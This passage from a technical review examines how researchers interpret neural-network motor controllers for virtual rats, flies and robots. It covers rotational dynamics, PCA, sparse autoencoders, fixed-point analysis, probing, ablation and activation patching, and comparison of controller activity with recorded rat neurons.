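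Rotations in the core were slower than those in the policy. In the double-tap task, the policy's fastest rotation was synchronized with the running stride, and its second fastest followed progress through the two taps. The core's fastest rotation occurred during the approach to a reward.

jPCA fits only rotations, so it returns a best-fitting rotation for any data, and the quality of the fit matters. Even a good fit is ambiguous for a repetitive movement like running, because activity that merely follows the legs would also rotate.

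Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, studied rotations in a task that does not repeat. They trained a network with a recurrent layer of 512 units to reach for targets with a flexible robot arm driven by up to 12 independently controlled artificial muscles. As with the rodent, the training used task rewards and no imitation. The recurrent layer's activity rotated during single reaches, and a rotational model fitted this activity significantly better than it fitted artificial data with the same covariances. Neither the layer that receives sensory input nor the muscle commands showed this rotation. A feedforward network, which has no memory, showed much weaker rotation on the same task and reached less accurately. The recurrent connections therefore seem to contribute to the rotation in this controller.

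The function of the rotation is harder to establish. The directions of activity that drive the arm to its target captured 80 to 90% of the target-related signal, while the rotating plane captured less than 15%. Chen and colleagues isolated the strongest rotating component and passed it through the rest of the network to the muscles. The arm moved roughly at right angles to the reach, so they infer that the rotation corrects the arm's course. An average angle near 90° is weak evidence alone, since half of all directions in three-dimensional space lie within 30° of perpendicular to any given line. The consistency of the angle is stronger evidence, as is its clear departure from 90° when the arm had only three independent controls. Chen and colleagues also tested the idea by pruning connections, which goes beyond recording activity.

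### Controllers trained by imitation

Zhang and colleagues applied PCA to two controllers trained on recordings of animals. For the mouse arm controller, they analysed the latent vector and the decoder's three 512-unit hidden layers across all reaches.

| Part of the controller | Variance explained by the first three components |
|---|---|
| Latent vector | 79.9% (43.4% by the first alone) |
| Early decoder layers | 54.6% |
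| Last decoder layer | 66.2% |

Activity spreads over more dimensions at the start of the decoder, then narrows to fewer towards the muscles. Zhang and colleagues connect this narrowing with motor synergies, the idea that nervous systems activate muscles in a few fixed combinations. In plots of the later layers, they also saw a torus, or doughnut shape, that followed the cycle of the reach.

The first three principal components explain 79.9% of the variance in the latent vector, but it is hard to judge how surprising this is without knowing the vector's length. The published settings give the mouse arm a latent vector of four numbers, in which case the fourth component would have to explain the remaining 20.1%. PCA ranks components by size, so the second and third would each have to explain at least that much, but together they explain only 36.5%. The vectors in this analysis must therefore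 have had more than four numbers.

For a layer of 512 units, 66.2% in three dimensions is a strong concentration. But the arm has only four joint angles and nine muscles, and it repeats similar reaches. Activity that tracks such limited behaviour will have few dimensions whatever the network's mechanism. The ring would also arise from the behaviour, because the arm and the target poses go through a cycle. These networks are feedforward by default, so their layers compute a fixed function of the present inputs and can't sustain a rhythm alone.

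For the fruit fly, Zhang and colleagues analyzed windows of 31 consecutive latent vectors. Each window covered about 0.06 seconds of walking and contained 1,860 numbers, 60 per vector. Position along the first component rose smoothly with walking speed, and the second and third components traced out the gait cycle. Both the average position on the first component and the frequency of the cycle predicted the fly's speed well.

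The way the latent vector is produced explains much of this pattern. The target poses are further from the current pose when the fly walks faster, so the encoder's input already contains information about speed. PCA shows that the encoder kept this information when compressing its input and arranged it along a nearly straight line, which training did not require. It doesn't show how the decoder uses position along that line to produce quicker steps. Zhang and colleagues present both analyses as examples of what can be done with a working controller, and say that they are not a complete account of the latent space.

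*Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a similar case, a controller for a four-legged robot whose decoder learned from computed examples of trotting and bounding on flat ground. In a PCA plot, the controller's latent commands formed a separate cluster for each gait, with smaller clusters inside for variations. On difficult terrain, the commands moved outside the original clusters, so an engineer can tell from the plot when the robot has left familiar conditions.

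### Phases of a gait

A more precise description would divide walking into phases and state a rule for each. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) attempted this in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, using HalfCheetah, a standard test body that has one front leg and one back leg and moves in a vertical plane. Seventeen numbers describe its state, and six torques drive it. The controller had learned to run from reward alone.

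The researchers took 5,000 time steps of running, flattened the states into a two-dimensional map and grouped neighbouring points into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which cluster comes next,

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log p(j|i),

where p(i) is the share of time in cluster i and p(j|i) the chance that cluster j follows it. H is zero if every cluster always leads to the same successor. Of the numbers from 2 to 20, ten gave the lowest value.

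The ten clusters can be interpreted as phases of the cheetah's movement. In phase 0 the cheetah is in the air, in phase 1 its front leg lands, and by phase 5 it is airborne again. It then returned directly to phase 0 in 276 cases. In 244 others it was leaning further back, landed on its rear leg or on both legs, and went through four extra phases before returning to the cycle.

For each phase, the team then fitted a simple model that predicts the torques by adding up separate contributions from the 17 state variables. In phase 5, the body's pitching speed mattered much more when the longer route followed. An average over the whole run would probably have hidden this. The models explained between 61 and 90% of the variance in the torques and did worst at landing. Yasui and colleagues argue that a model needn't reproduce every torque to show which variables the controller responds to. That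 is reasonable for a qualitative description, but the cheetah could well fall over if the less accurate models supplied its torques.

The paper describes the phases as something the controller has acquired internally, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The clusters consist of body states, and the models relate body states to torques. The analysis doesn't use the network's 512 hidden units, so it could have been done with only a film of the cheetah and a record of its torques. A follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), extends the method to simulated bodies of several shapes and finds cleaner, more ring-like cycles. It leaves interpreting the decisions within each phase to future work.

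The study of maze and video-game players by Li and colleagues, whose networks settled into stable loops, did examine hidden activity, and it included a control that the other studies could use. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to compare the layout of the loops with the layout of the behaviours. This method finds pairs of directions, one in each data set, along which the two vary together most closely. In trained networks the correlation stayed above 0.7 for ten successive pairs. In a randomised network constrained to output the same actions, it held for about three pairs and then collapsed. Some resemblance between activity and behaviour is therefore present in any network that produces the behaviour, and only resemblance beyond that level is evidence about learning.

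### Sparse features

PCA returns at most as many directions as there are units, all at right angles to each other. A network may use more directions than that, and they may not be at right angles. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a controller tracks far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity is spread over several units.

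A sparse autoencoder, a tool that became popular in research on language models, tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activity h from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at once. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses the version

a = TopK(ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)), ĥ = W₂a + b.

The first step computes a value for each feature, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the K largest. The second step rebuilds the activity from the remaining values. In this case, the method uses 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at a time, and the training data come from 500 attempts at robot tasks. The aim is to find features that accompany success or failure.

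The network in that study is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is quite different from a controller that turns joint angles into torques, but the method needs only a large amount of recorded activity, which virtual animals can provide.

Naming the features would be harder. A language model's features affect words that people can read, but a controller's features affect torques, which have no obvious meaning. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which researchers first mark events in the recorded behaviour without looking at the features, then score each feature by how well it matches those events. For a rat, the events might be footfalls or the start of a rear. The paper also warns against assuming that a robot controller's features will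 separate cleanly. Even a feature that matches footfalls perfectly may only register that a foot has landed.

### Fixed points and moving bodies

The methods so far describe where activity goes. Fixed-point analysis is more ambitious, since it uses the weights to work out where activity would go from any starting point. A recurrent network computes its next state F(h, x) from its present state h and its input x. Researchers freeze the input at one value and search for states that minimise

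q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖².

Where q is zero, the network's state stays the same from one step to the next, so it is a fixed point. Researchers then calculate the Jacobian matrix ∂F/∂h, which describes how a tiny displacement from that point changes in one step. Displacements shrink along directions whose eigenvalues have a size below 1 and grow along those where the size is above 1. Complex eigenvalues produce spirals. For example, a network can store one bit with two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them, and an input pulse pushes the state from one side to the other.

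*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, traces fixed-point analysis to Sussillo and Barak and reports that it has succeeded on networks that store bits, generate sine waves and make decisions that depend on context. Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, so the arrangement is a good candidate for a short explanation, at least in these tasks, none of which involves controlling a body.

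A body makes it impossible to hold the input still. Take a controller with a single unit h and a body with a single variable x:

h′ = 0.5h + x, x′ = x − b·h.

If we freeze x at 1, h settles at 2 and its distance from 2 halves at every step, so the analysis gives a stable fixed point. But when the body can respond, it moves at h = 2, so the system can't rest there. The only resting state is x = h = 0, and the size of the swings around it changes by a factor of √(0.5 + b) per step. With the same controller and the same frozen-input fixed point, the swings die away when b = 0.3 (a factor of 0.89) and grow without limit when b = 0.8 (a factor of 1.14).

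*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) combines the state of the network and the state of its surroundings into one vector and analyses a single matrix for both. This works well when both are linear, but the contact between a rat's foot and the floor is nonlinear.

Analyzing a network with its inputs frozen can still be informative if the network settles much faster than the body moves, because its activity then stays near a fixed point that shifts as the body does. Beer calculated his map of resting speeds this way, and it helped explain the agent once he had allowed for the neurons' delays. In the virtual rodent, however, the policy units vary on about the same timescale as the movements, so activity may never come near the fixed points. A safer method is to approximate the network locally with linear equations, as Chen and colleagues did for their arm. Their equations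 accounted for 90 to 100% of the variance in how the network's state evolved. A feedforward controller, such as the default MIMIC-MJX network, carries no internal state from one step to the next, so it has no fixed points to find.

### Present in the activity, but perhaps unused

The simplest way to find out what a layer encodes is to train a second model, called a probe or decoder, to predict some quantity from the layer's activity. *SleepWalking* (2026) reports such tests layer by layer in robots that walk without cameras. In the second hidden layer, a linear probe predicted the direction of gravity relative to the body with an R² (1 is perfect) of 0.85 in a four-legged robot and 0.69 in a humanoid. For the reconstructed heights of the surrounding ground, the R² was 0.72 in the four-legged robot and 0.92 in the humanoid. The paper suggests that evidence about terrain is organised more around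 the tilt of the body in the four-legged robot, and more around the shape of the ground in the humanoid.

That may be right, but the probes also recovered the robot's previous action with high accuracy, and controllers of this kind commonly receive the previous action as input. A layer with hundreds of units tends to pass on traces of its input, and a probe finds these traces whether or not any later connection uses them.

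A decoder may be able to predict an agent's future position from its network's activity even if the network doesn't represent the future. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a recurrent network to find food and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. From its hidden state, a decoder could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they call a strong indicator of planning. But the agent also learned to track its own position, because training rewarded that separately, and it tended to walk between food patches it remembered. Its current position, heading and memory of the patches might be enough for a good forecast. In a motion-imitation controller, decoding the future would be even weaker evidence of planning, because the input includes the next five poses.

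Lampinen and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode its content and if changing the pattern alters the behaviour as that content predicts. Even a complete recording can show only that the first condition is met.

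## What changing a controller's parts shows

Suppose a unit in a rat controller becomes active whenever a hind foot lands. To find out whether the unit triggers the push that follows or only responds to the landing, an experimenter can switch it on while the foot is in the air and see whether the leg pushes.

If y is the controller's command and h the activity of the unit, the experiment measures

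Δ = y(h set to a chosen value) − y(h left alone).

Both terms use the same body state, inputs and random numbers, so any difference between them must come from the change to h. A correlation, by contrast, compares moments that also differ in many other ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers who find a pattern with PCA or a sparse autoencoder therefore often use an intervention as the final test of whether the pattern matters.

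Four kinds of intervention are common:

- Clamping holds a unit at a fixed value while the rest of the network runs normally.
- Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by clamping it to zero or to its average.
- Overwriting, or activation patching, replaces a unit's activity with activity recorded at another moment.
- Input substitution changes what the network receives and leaves its internal parts alone.

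Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a part. Overwriting tests whether a pattern of activity in that part is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Silencing and replaying units in the virtual rodent

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* applied both methods to the task-trained rodent, examining two trained networks as they performed the double tap. The networks reliably used two movements, rearing and a spinning jump, to reach the orb. The rodent's makers ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during these movements, then clamped groups of them to their average values between the two taps.

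Clamping 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump, and in the example trial the rodent couldn't perform it at all. With core units clamped instead, the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Clamping core units also reduced task success less than clamping policy units did, across several group sizes. This fits the division of labour that the similarity analysis suggested, and adds evidence that the network uses the activity of these units.

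The researchers then tried to evoke movements by recording the average course of a layer's activity during a natural behaviour and replaying it in the same layer at another time. During the double tap, this sometimes made the rodent spin as it does when searching the maze. Replay worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it rarely produced spins but occasionally produced dashes like those many of the networks made when foraging.

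Success also depended on the rodent's posture and on what it was already doing. This is expected in a closed loop, where a command's effect depends on the state of the body. A claim that certain units "produce spinning" is therefore incomplete without the postures in which they do so.

The clamping experiment is good evidence that the jump depends on the final policy layer, but weaker evidence that it depends on the particular units clamped. Each layer has 128 units, and the researchers silenced 64 in the final one, which produces the motor commands. Silencing any 64 units there might spoil a jump. The researchers compared layers with each other, but the paper reports no comparison with 64 units picked at random. Much of the evidence is also example trials and videos from only two networks.

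### Rearranging the noise in the latent vector

Aldarondo and colleagues changed the noise in a controller that does imitate real rats, instead of silencing its units. They wanted to test the minimal intervention principle from optimal feedback control theory, which holds that a good controller corrects only the deviations that affect success.

Suppose two fingers must press with a combined force of ten newtons. If one finger presses too hard by e₁ and the other by e₂, only the sum e₁ + e₂ affects the result. A controller that also corrected the difference e₁ − e₂ would use extra effort without improving the result, so the difference should vary more than the sum. Researchers have widely observed this pattern in animals, whose movements vary less in ways that affect the task.

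The rat controller can show a similar pattern in its latent vector. The training penalty, as described earlier, pulls the standard deviation σ of each latent number towards 1. Suppose that noise in one of these numbers reduces the reward by ½kσ², where k measures how much harm the noise does, and that the penalty has weight β. The total cost is then smallest when

σ² = β / (β + k).

Harmless noise (k = 0) stays at σ = 1. If k is 99 times β, σ falls to 0.1. Training should therefore make the controller precise where errors are harmful and leave it noisy elsewhere.

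To see whether this had happened, Aldarondo and colleagues drew 50 latent vectors at every frame instead of one, passed each through the decoder and measured how much the resulting torques varied. The pattern of variability changed with behaviour so consistently that a simple classifier could identify the behaviour from the 60 standard deviations alone.

So far this is another correlation. The researchers then intervened by comparing three arrangements of the noise. The first was the learned arrangement, and the second gave every latent number the same amount. The third reversed the ranking in each frame, so that standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The researchers rescaled the noise so that the total was equal in all three. The uniform and reversed arrangements both made imitation worse, and the virtual rat strayed too far from the recording more often.

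No one can run this experiment on a rat. Measuring variability at a single moment requires returning the animal to exactly the same state many times, but a living animal passes through each state only once. For real neurons, Aldarondo and colleagues had to substitute the variance of spike counts over a one-second sliding window, which mixes noise with real changes in activity. An experimenter also cannot redistribute noise among a rat's neurons while keeping the total fixed.

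Wang-Chen and Ramdya count the result as evidence for the minimal intervention principle, and for this controller that seems right. The result isn't very surprising, since the reward and the penalty in the formula above together favour such an arrangement. Aldarondo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the compression and stress that the noise itself doesn't improve performance. Part of the damage may occur simply because the decoder was trained with one arrangement of noise, which rarely included large errors in the numbers that are normally precise. Training another controller with uniform noise from the start would help to separate the two explanations.

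The experiment used a controller with a feedforward decoder, to avoid effects that build up over time, whereas the team's main comparisons with rat neurons used a recurrent decoder. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) revised the number of rat neurons in the study, but this doesn't affect the result, which comes entirely from simulation.

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* describes a related experiment on SCAMPER, the virtual rat that can move without a recording. The researchers kept the decoder fixed and changed the source of its latent vectors, running 842 five-second trials at each noise level. With vectors from the motion prior and little noise, the rat stayed mostly within an area the size of the arena in the recordings, although the virtual floor had no wall. It roamed further with vectors from the behaviour prior. Since the decoder was the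 same, the latent vectors must account for the difference. More noise made the movements more varied, but with the motion prior they became as varied as those of real rats only at very high noise, when they were also less realistic.

### A depth branch that does nothing

A diagram of a network shows which paths a signal could take. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, from September 2026, shows how much these paths can differ from the one the controller relies on. The controller drives a simulated humanoid robot, so it isn't a model of how any animal moves. Its training records are unavailable. Its core has 3,609 recurrent states, labeled after neurons in a map of the male fruit fly's nervous system.

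In the diagram, information reaches the core by two routes. One carries 82 numbers about the body and the commanded speed. The other starts with a depth image of the ground, passes through a branch with its own memory and delivers 128 numbers. The core updates its state h from these inputs, u, by

h′ = (1 − α)h + α · ReLU(hW + uB + b),

where W contains the recurrent weights, B the input weights, b a constant for each state, and α, between 0.15 and 0.71, sets how quickly each state changes. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The 135 states labelled as motor neurons then determine target angles for 15 joints in the legs and waist.

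The researchers tested the robot on seven terrains, including slopes and stairs, at three speeds and with three starting directions. It succeeded in 61 of these 63 conditions, meaning that it stayed up for 12 seconds and covered at least 70% of the commanded distance. A reference controller that received the true heights of the ground succeeded in 62.

They then reset h to zero before every step in the 21 conditions with a straight start. Success fell from 19 of 21 to none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. At 252 moments from the normal runs, both successful and unsuccessful, they also replaced one input or state for a single step and recorded the largest change in any of the 15 outputs.

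| What the researchers replaced | Typical largest change in an output (median) |
|---|---|
| Depth image, with three artificial patterns | 0 |
| Memory of the depth branch | 0 |
| Body signals and commands | 1.507 |
| State of the core, after the first step of a run | 2.436 |

The controller multiplies its outputs by 0.25 to get joint angles in radians, so a change of 2.436 moves a joint's target by about 35 degrees. The depth branch had no effect because its 128 outputs were zero in all 37,785 steps. The robot climbed stairs using only its body signals and the state of its core, though someone who had read only the diagram might have thought it used vision.

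The depth branch was tested only with artificial images. The depth image was blank throughout the walking trials, and each substitute lasted only one step, although the branch has a memory in which the effects of a changed image might build up. The branch is inactive under these conditions, but a stream of real depth images might still activate it.

### States the network never meets

The reset of the humanoid's core also has a weakness that many interventions share. Every run starts with h at zero, but during normal walking the network never returns to that state. With h at zero, the update becomes

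h′ = α · ReLU(uB + b).

The reset therefore removes the memory and the interactions between states. It also shrinks the activity that reaches the joints, because α is always below 1, so the robot may have fallen partly because its commands were too weak. Resetting the core to a typical walking state would remove the memory without weakening the commands as much. The researchers conclude only that this controller depends on its carried state. They don't claim that the experiment shows any benefit from the fly's wiring, since showing one would require training comparable networks without that wiring.

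Overwriting can also create unnatural states, even when each value comes from a real recording. Grant and colleagues give a simple proof. Suppose the activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius r. An experimenter takes the first unit's value from a moment when the pair was at (r, 0) and the second's from a moment when it was at (0, r). The combination, (r, r), is r√2 from the centre, 41% further out than the activity ever reaches. This can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the units. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states when they applied three common methods to trained networks.

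Many departures from normal activity are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activity h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. But an unnatural state may activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use. In the test of rearing described earlier, copying activity from a rear into a walk might stiffen the hind legs through such a pathway. The experimenter would then see the predicted result and accept a wrong explanation.

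Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect interventions that succeed only through pathways a model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence. By switching these pathways off, they identified which of about 1.4 million interventions had succeeded only because of them. The distance between altered and normal activity was of little use for detecting these misleading interventions. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance because the misleading interventions often stayed closer to normal activity than the sound ones did.

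A better test looks at later layers. Liu and Chen forced the units there to stay within their ranges from normal runs and checked whether the result survived. This exposed most of the false successes in which individual units had left their normal ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially prone to false successes. On the pronoun task, when individual units could reveal the planted pathways, 81 to 100% of one such method's successes relied mainly on those pathways.

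Planting pathways shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of the problem in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. But in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when they excluded the directions that normally carry the answer from the search. Ordinary overwriting is probably safer than an optimised search, at least in language models.

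A small departure from normal behavior can grow over many steps in a controller, a difficulty that a language model answering one question doesn't have. An odd command moves the body into an odd posture, which makes the network's next sensor inputs unfamiliar too. Aldarondo and colleagues ended runs that strayed too far from the recording, partly because unfamiliar inputs might have made the network's activity unpredictable.

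### Parts that cover for each other

Suppose a virtual rat extends its knee whenever the combined activity of two units exceeds 0.5, and that each unit has activity 1 during standing and 0 while the leg swings. Ablating either unit during standing changes nothing, because the other still provides 1, so ablation suggests that neither unit controls the knee. Overwriting either unit's activity with 1 during the swing extends the knee, which suggests that each unit does control it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When parts are redundant, each can be sufficient for an outcome without being necessary, so the two methods can disagree even when both work perfectly.

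Such redundancy exists in trained networks. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute most to this choice. The model's normal preference for the right name is 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, yet removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing one part at a time cannot distinguish a backup that is completely inactive in the intact network from an irrelevant part.

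Gong and colleagues found the backups by removing the three main heads and measuring how much more each remaining head mattered than before. This score ranked a backup above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 66% for the best method that used only the intact network. Repeating this with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

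The word "backup" suggests that a part switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different mechanism, in which the compensating part was pushing against the main part all along. Removing the main part also removes what the other part was opposing, so the behaviour partly survives. To test this, they varied the main part's signal λ gradually, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution E of other parts. Most followed a straight line,

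E = c + γλ,

where c is a constant and γ is negative for a part that opposes the signal. Of 81 parts in four language models, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the responses at intermediate values fairly well. A part that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend instead.

Setting a unit to zero, to its average or to a value from another run therefore changes it by different amounts, which researchers usually don't measure. In a virtual animal, they could control the size of the change by moving a group of units step by step from their walking pattern to their rearing pattern. A steady rise in hind-leg torque would suggest a different mechanism from a sudden jump. These findings about compensation come from language models, and controllers may differ.

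A controller can also compensate through the body. If silencing a unit weakens a leg, the leg falls behind the recording, the sensors register the error, and the controller may respond with more torque. The animal then walks almost normally even though the unit was contributing to every step. To detect this, researchers should measure both the immediate change in the command, with the body held in the same state, and the movement that follows. The humanoid study measured both when it tested the state of the core.

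### Cuts too coarse to locate a function

Resetting all 3,609 states of the humanoid's core shows that the controller needs something in the core. Finding out what the core does requires changing smaller parts of it and making fair comparisons. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), for example, reports ablations of named cell types, which are possible because that controller has parts modelled on known neurons. In an ordinary controller, researchers have to find meaningful groups of units themselves.

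*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome of an ablation can also depend on the replacement value, how researchers score the output and which data they use for comparison. Even accurately locating an effect may not show researchers where to make a repair. The paper cites work on language models in which the layer where an intervention located a fact did not predict the best layer for editing it.

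The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence together. Overwriting should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the results should hold for new cases. Of the three controller experiments, the virtual rodent study comes closest, because it used both ablation and replay. None of the three replaced the original circuit with a simpler one, which would be the most direct way to show that a circuit with a short explanation can control the body.

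Full access makes smaller changes easy to test, but there are many to try. Resetting the humanoid's states one at a time in all 21 conditions would take 75,789 runs, each at most 12 seconds of simulated time. If either of two states can compensate for the loss of the other, researchers would also need to test pairs. There are more than 6.5 million pairs, and groups of three would add more. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this search, but someone must first identify the main group to remove.

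## Comparing controllers with recordings from real brains

Ablating and replaying units can reveal how a controller works, but showing that a rat works the same way requires recordings from rats. Aldarondo and colleagues planned their study around such recordings. While cameras filmed the seven rats, electrodes recorded the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of neurons in the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum. The motor cortex sends fibres to the spinal cord and helps control voluntary movement. The dorsolateral striatum is a deeper region that receives dense input from the cortex. It belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting, learning and controlling movements.

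The virtual rat later imitated all 607 hours of this behaviour. The team could therefore match every moment of the neural recordings with the activity of each unit in the controller as the simulated body made nearly the same movement.

In August 2025, Aldarondo and colleagues corrected the neural data. A bug in the program that extracts spikes had deleted spikes from some cells for short, regular periods, which led the quality filters to reject cells that the electrodes had tracked well. The corrected data contain 2,654 presumed single neurons from the striatum and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The team repeated the analyses and reports the same findings, with effects of similar size. This is mildly reassuring, because the 1,739 extra neurons could have shown that the original findings were due to chance, but they come from the same seven rats.

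### Predicting the spikes of single neurons

No unit in the controller is the counterpart of a particular neuron in the rat, so researchers can't compare them one by one. They can instead fit an encoding model, which predicts a neuron's spikes from a list of features. In a common form, the expected number of spikes in a short time bin t is

λₜ = exp(b + Σₖ wₖxₖₜ),

where xₖₜ is the value of feature k. Researchers fit the constant b and the weights w separately for each neuron, using part of the recording, and test the predictions on the rest. If the neuron fires yₜ spikes, the prediction earns a score of yₜ ln λₜ − λₜ, leaving out a term that is the same for every model. When one spike occurs, a model that expected 0.5 spikes scores −1.19 and a model that expected 0.1 scores −2.40. In a silent bin they score −0.5 and −0.1, so a model can't win by predicting spikes all the time.

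The activity of a rat's neurons can be predicted from measurements of its movement or from the activity of the controller's units. In both striatum and cortex, the controller's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than posture, velocity or force did. The corrected version of this comparison covers 1,788 striatal and 1,095 cortical neurons. The forces came from the simulation because nobody had measured them in the rats, so the rats' true muscle forces might have predicted the neurons' activity better.

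A controller's units may predict a neuron's firing better than measured features of movement do because they provide a richer set of features, even if the controller and the brain share no mechanism. Suppose a neuron's firing depends on the speed of a paw multiplied by its height. A model that receives speed and height as separate features can only approximate this, but a layer of hundreds of units probably contains some that respond to the combination.

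### Comparing whole behaviours

Representational similarity analysis, which researchers had already used on the task-trained rodent, is less prone to this problem because its basic form fits no weights. Here it compares two tables, one showing how similar the rat's average neural activity is between each pair of behaviours, and the other showing the same for the controller's activity. If neurons in the striatum respond similarly during two kinds of walking but very differently during grooming, a matching controller should show the same pattern.

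In this comparison too, the controller matched the recordings better than the measured features of movement did. Averaging removes the timing of activity within each behaviour, and features that account for much of the variance dominate the distances, as Lampinen and colleagues found in their small networks. Encoding models have different weaknesses, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone. The controller's variability from one behaviour to another also resembled that of the neurons in the same recordings.

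### What the match depends on

Aldarondo and colleagues varied the controllers to find out why they resembled the brain. Controllers that imitated the rats better also matched the neural activity more closely. This suggests that the match depends on more than a network's size and its posture inputs.

They also trained controllers for bodies with altered masses. The logic is clearest for a single joint that swings a mass m at the end of a light limb of length l. The torque it needs is

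τ = m·l²·θ″ + m·g·l·sin θ,

where θ is the limb's angle from hanging straight down, θ″ its angular acceleration and g the strength of gravity. The same movement θ(t) requires a different torque if m changes. Controllers for altered bodies follow the same filmed poses, so if the neurons reflected only poses, these controllers should match them about as well as before. Altering the masses often weakened the match.

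This result ties the match most closely to the physics of the rat's body, but the effect is reported only as happening "often". In the formula, doubling the mass doubles every torque and leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so an analysis that ignores overall scale might show little difference. Making only the head heavier would change the pattern of forces more. A controller with an unsuitable body may also imitate less well, which could itself weaken the match, since poorer imitators matched the brain less closely. Comparing altered and unaltered bodies at equal imitation accuracy would separate the effect of body physics from that of poorer imitation.

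The team then tested forward models, which predict the body's next state using the forces applied to it, and forecasting models, which predict it without them. Neither kind matched the brain recordings better than the controller did, so a network does not beat the controller just by being large and processing the same movements.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the rival models were trained on data from the trained controllers. These data were the simulated rat's states and torques, which already reflected one particular solution to the control problem. A forward model in a living rat would instead learn from the rat's own commands and muscles, and the experiment gives no direct evidence of how well such a model would match the neural recordings.

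Controllers with several different architectures matched the neurons about equally well. This counts in favour of the inverse dynamics hypothesis, because the match does not depend on one particular design. But if recurrent and feedforward decoders fit the brain about equally well, neuroscientists can't use the fit to decide which kind of circuit to look for. Wang-Chen and Ramdya also note that artificial networks often lack biological realism in both their connections and the physiology of their units. At best, the comparison identifies the function that a brain region computes, but not the circuit that computes it.

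### Do these regions compute forces?

The idea that brains contain inverse models is older than the virtual rat. The Harvard Gazette article on the study reports that scientists believe brains use inverse dynamics models to guide movement. Aldarondo and colleagues cautiously describe their results as "consistent with both regions implementing inverse dynamics", but the results are also consistent with several other hypotheses.

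One possibility is that the neurons encode a complicated combination of movement features. Aldarondo and colleagues grant that a suitable combination should predict the neurons as well as the controller does. This has to be true for a feedforward controller, because its activity is a function of the body's state and the poses it should reach next. They reply that a combination of features only describes neural activity, whereas the controller also moves a body. Training also produced the controller's combination without using the neural data, so it wasn't selected from many candidates because it happened to fit.

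That is a good reason to prefer the controller as a model, but it doesn't settle what the neurons do. The torque formula above combines angle and acceleration, so "this neuron encodes a combination of movement features" and "this neuron takes part in computing torque" can describe the same recording. If a rat carried a small weight and still moved exactly as before, the neuron's activity would stay the same if it encoded a fixed combination of movement features, but would change if it were part of an inverse model that had adapted to the weight. The altered simulations address this question in the model, but the rats' bodies stayed the same.

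A region could also resemble the controller because it receives a copy of the motor command. Almani and colleagues describe fibres that run from the cortex to the spinal cord and branch to deeper brain structures, and researchers think these branches carry such copies. A region that received them, perhaps to monitor movement or learn from it, might match the controller very well without computing any forces. This possibility is especially relevant to the striatum, because the basal ganglia have no direct connection to the spinal cord and influence movement through other structures.

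The laboratory that ran the rat study has produced evidence for this alternative. In a 2023 study listed in the Ölveczky Lab's *Publications*, Hardcastle, Marshall and colleagues compared the role of the sensorimotor striatum in learned skills and in behaviours that all rats show. Destroying the region in both hemispheres had no discernible effect on grooming, rearing or walking, although its neurons reflected these movements. Its neurons also encoded learned and natural behaviours very differently. These three natural behaviours make up much of what the virtual rat imitated. If rats can do all three without this region, it can't be the only place that computes the necessary forces, however well its activity matches the controller's.

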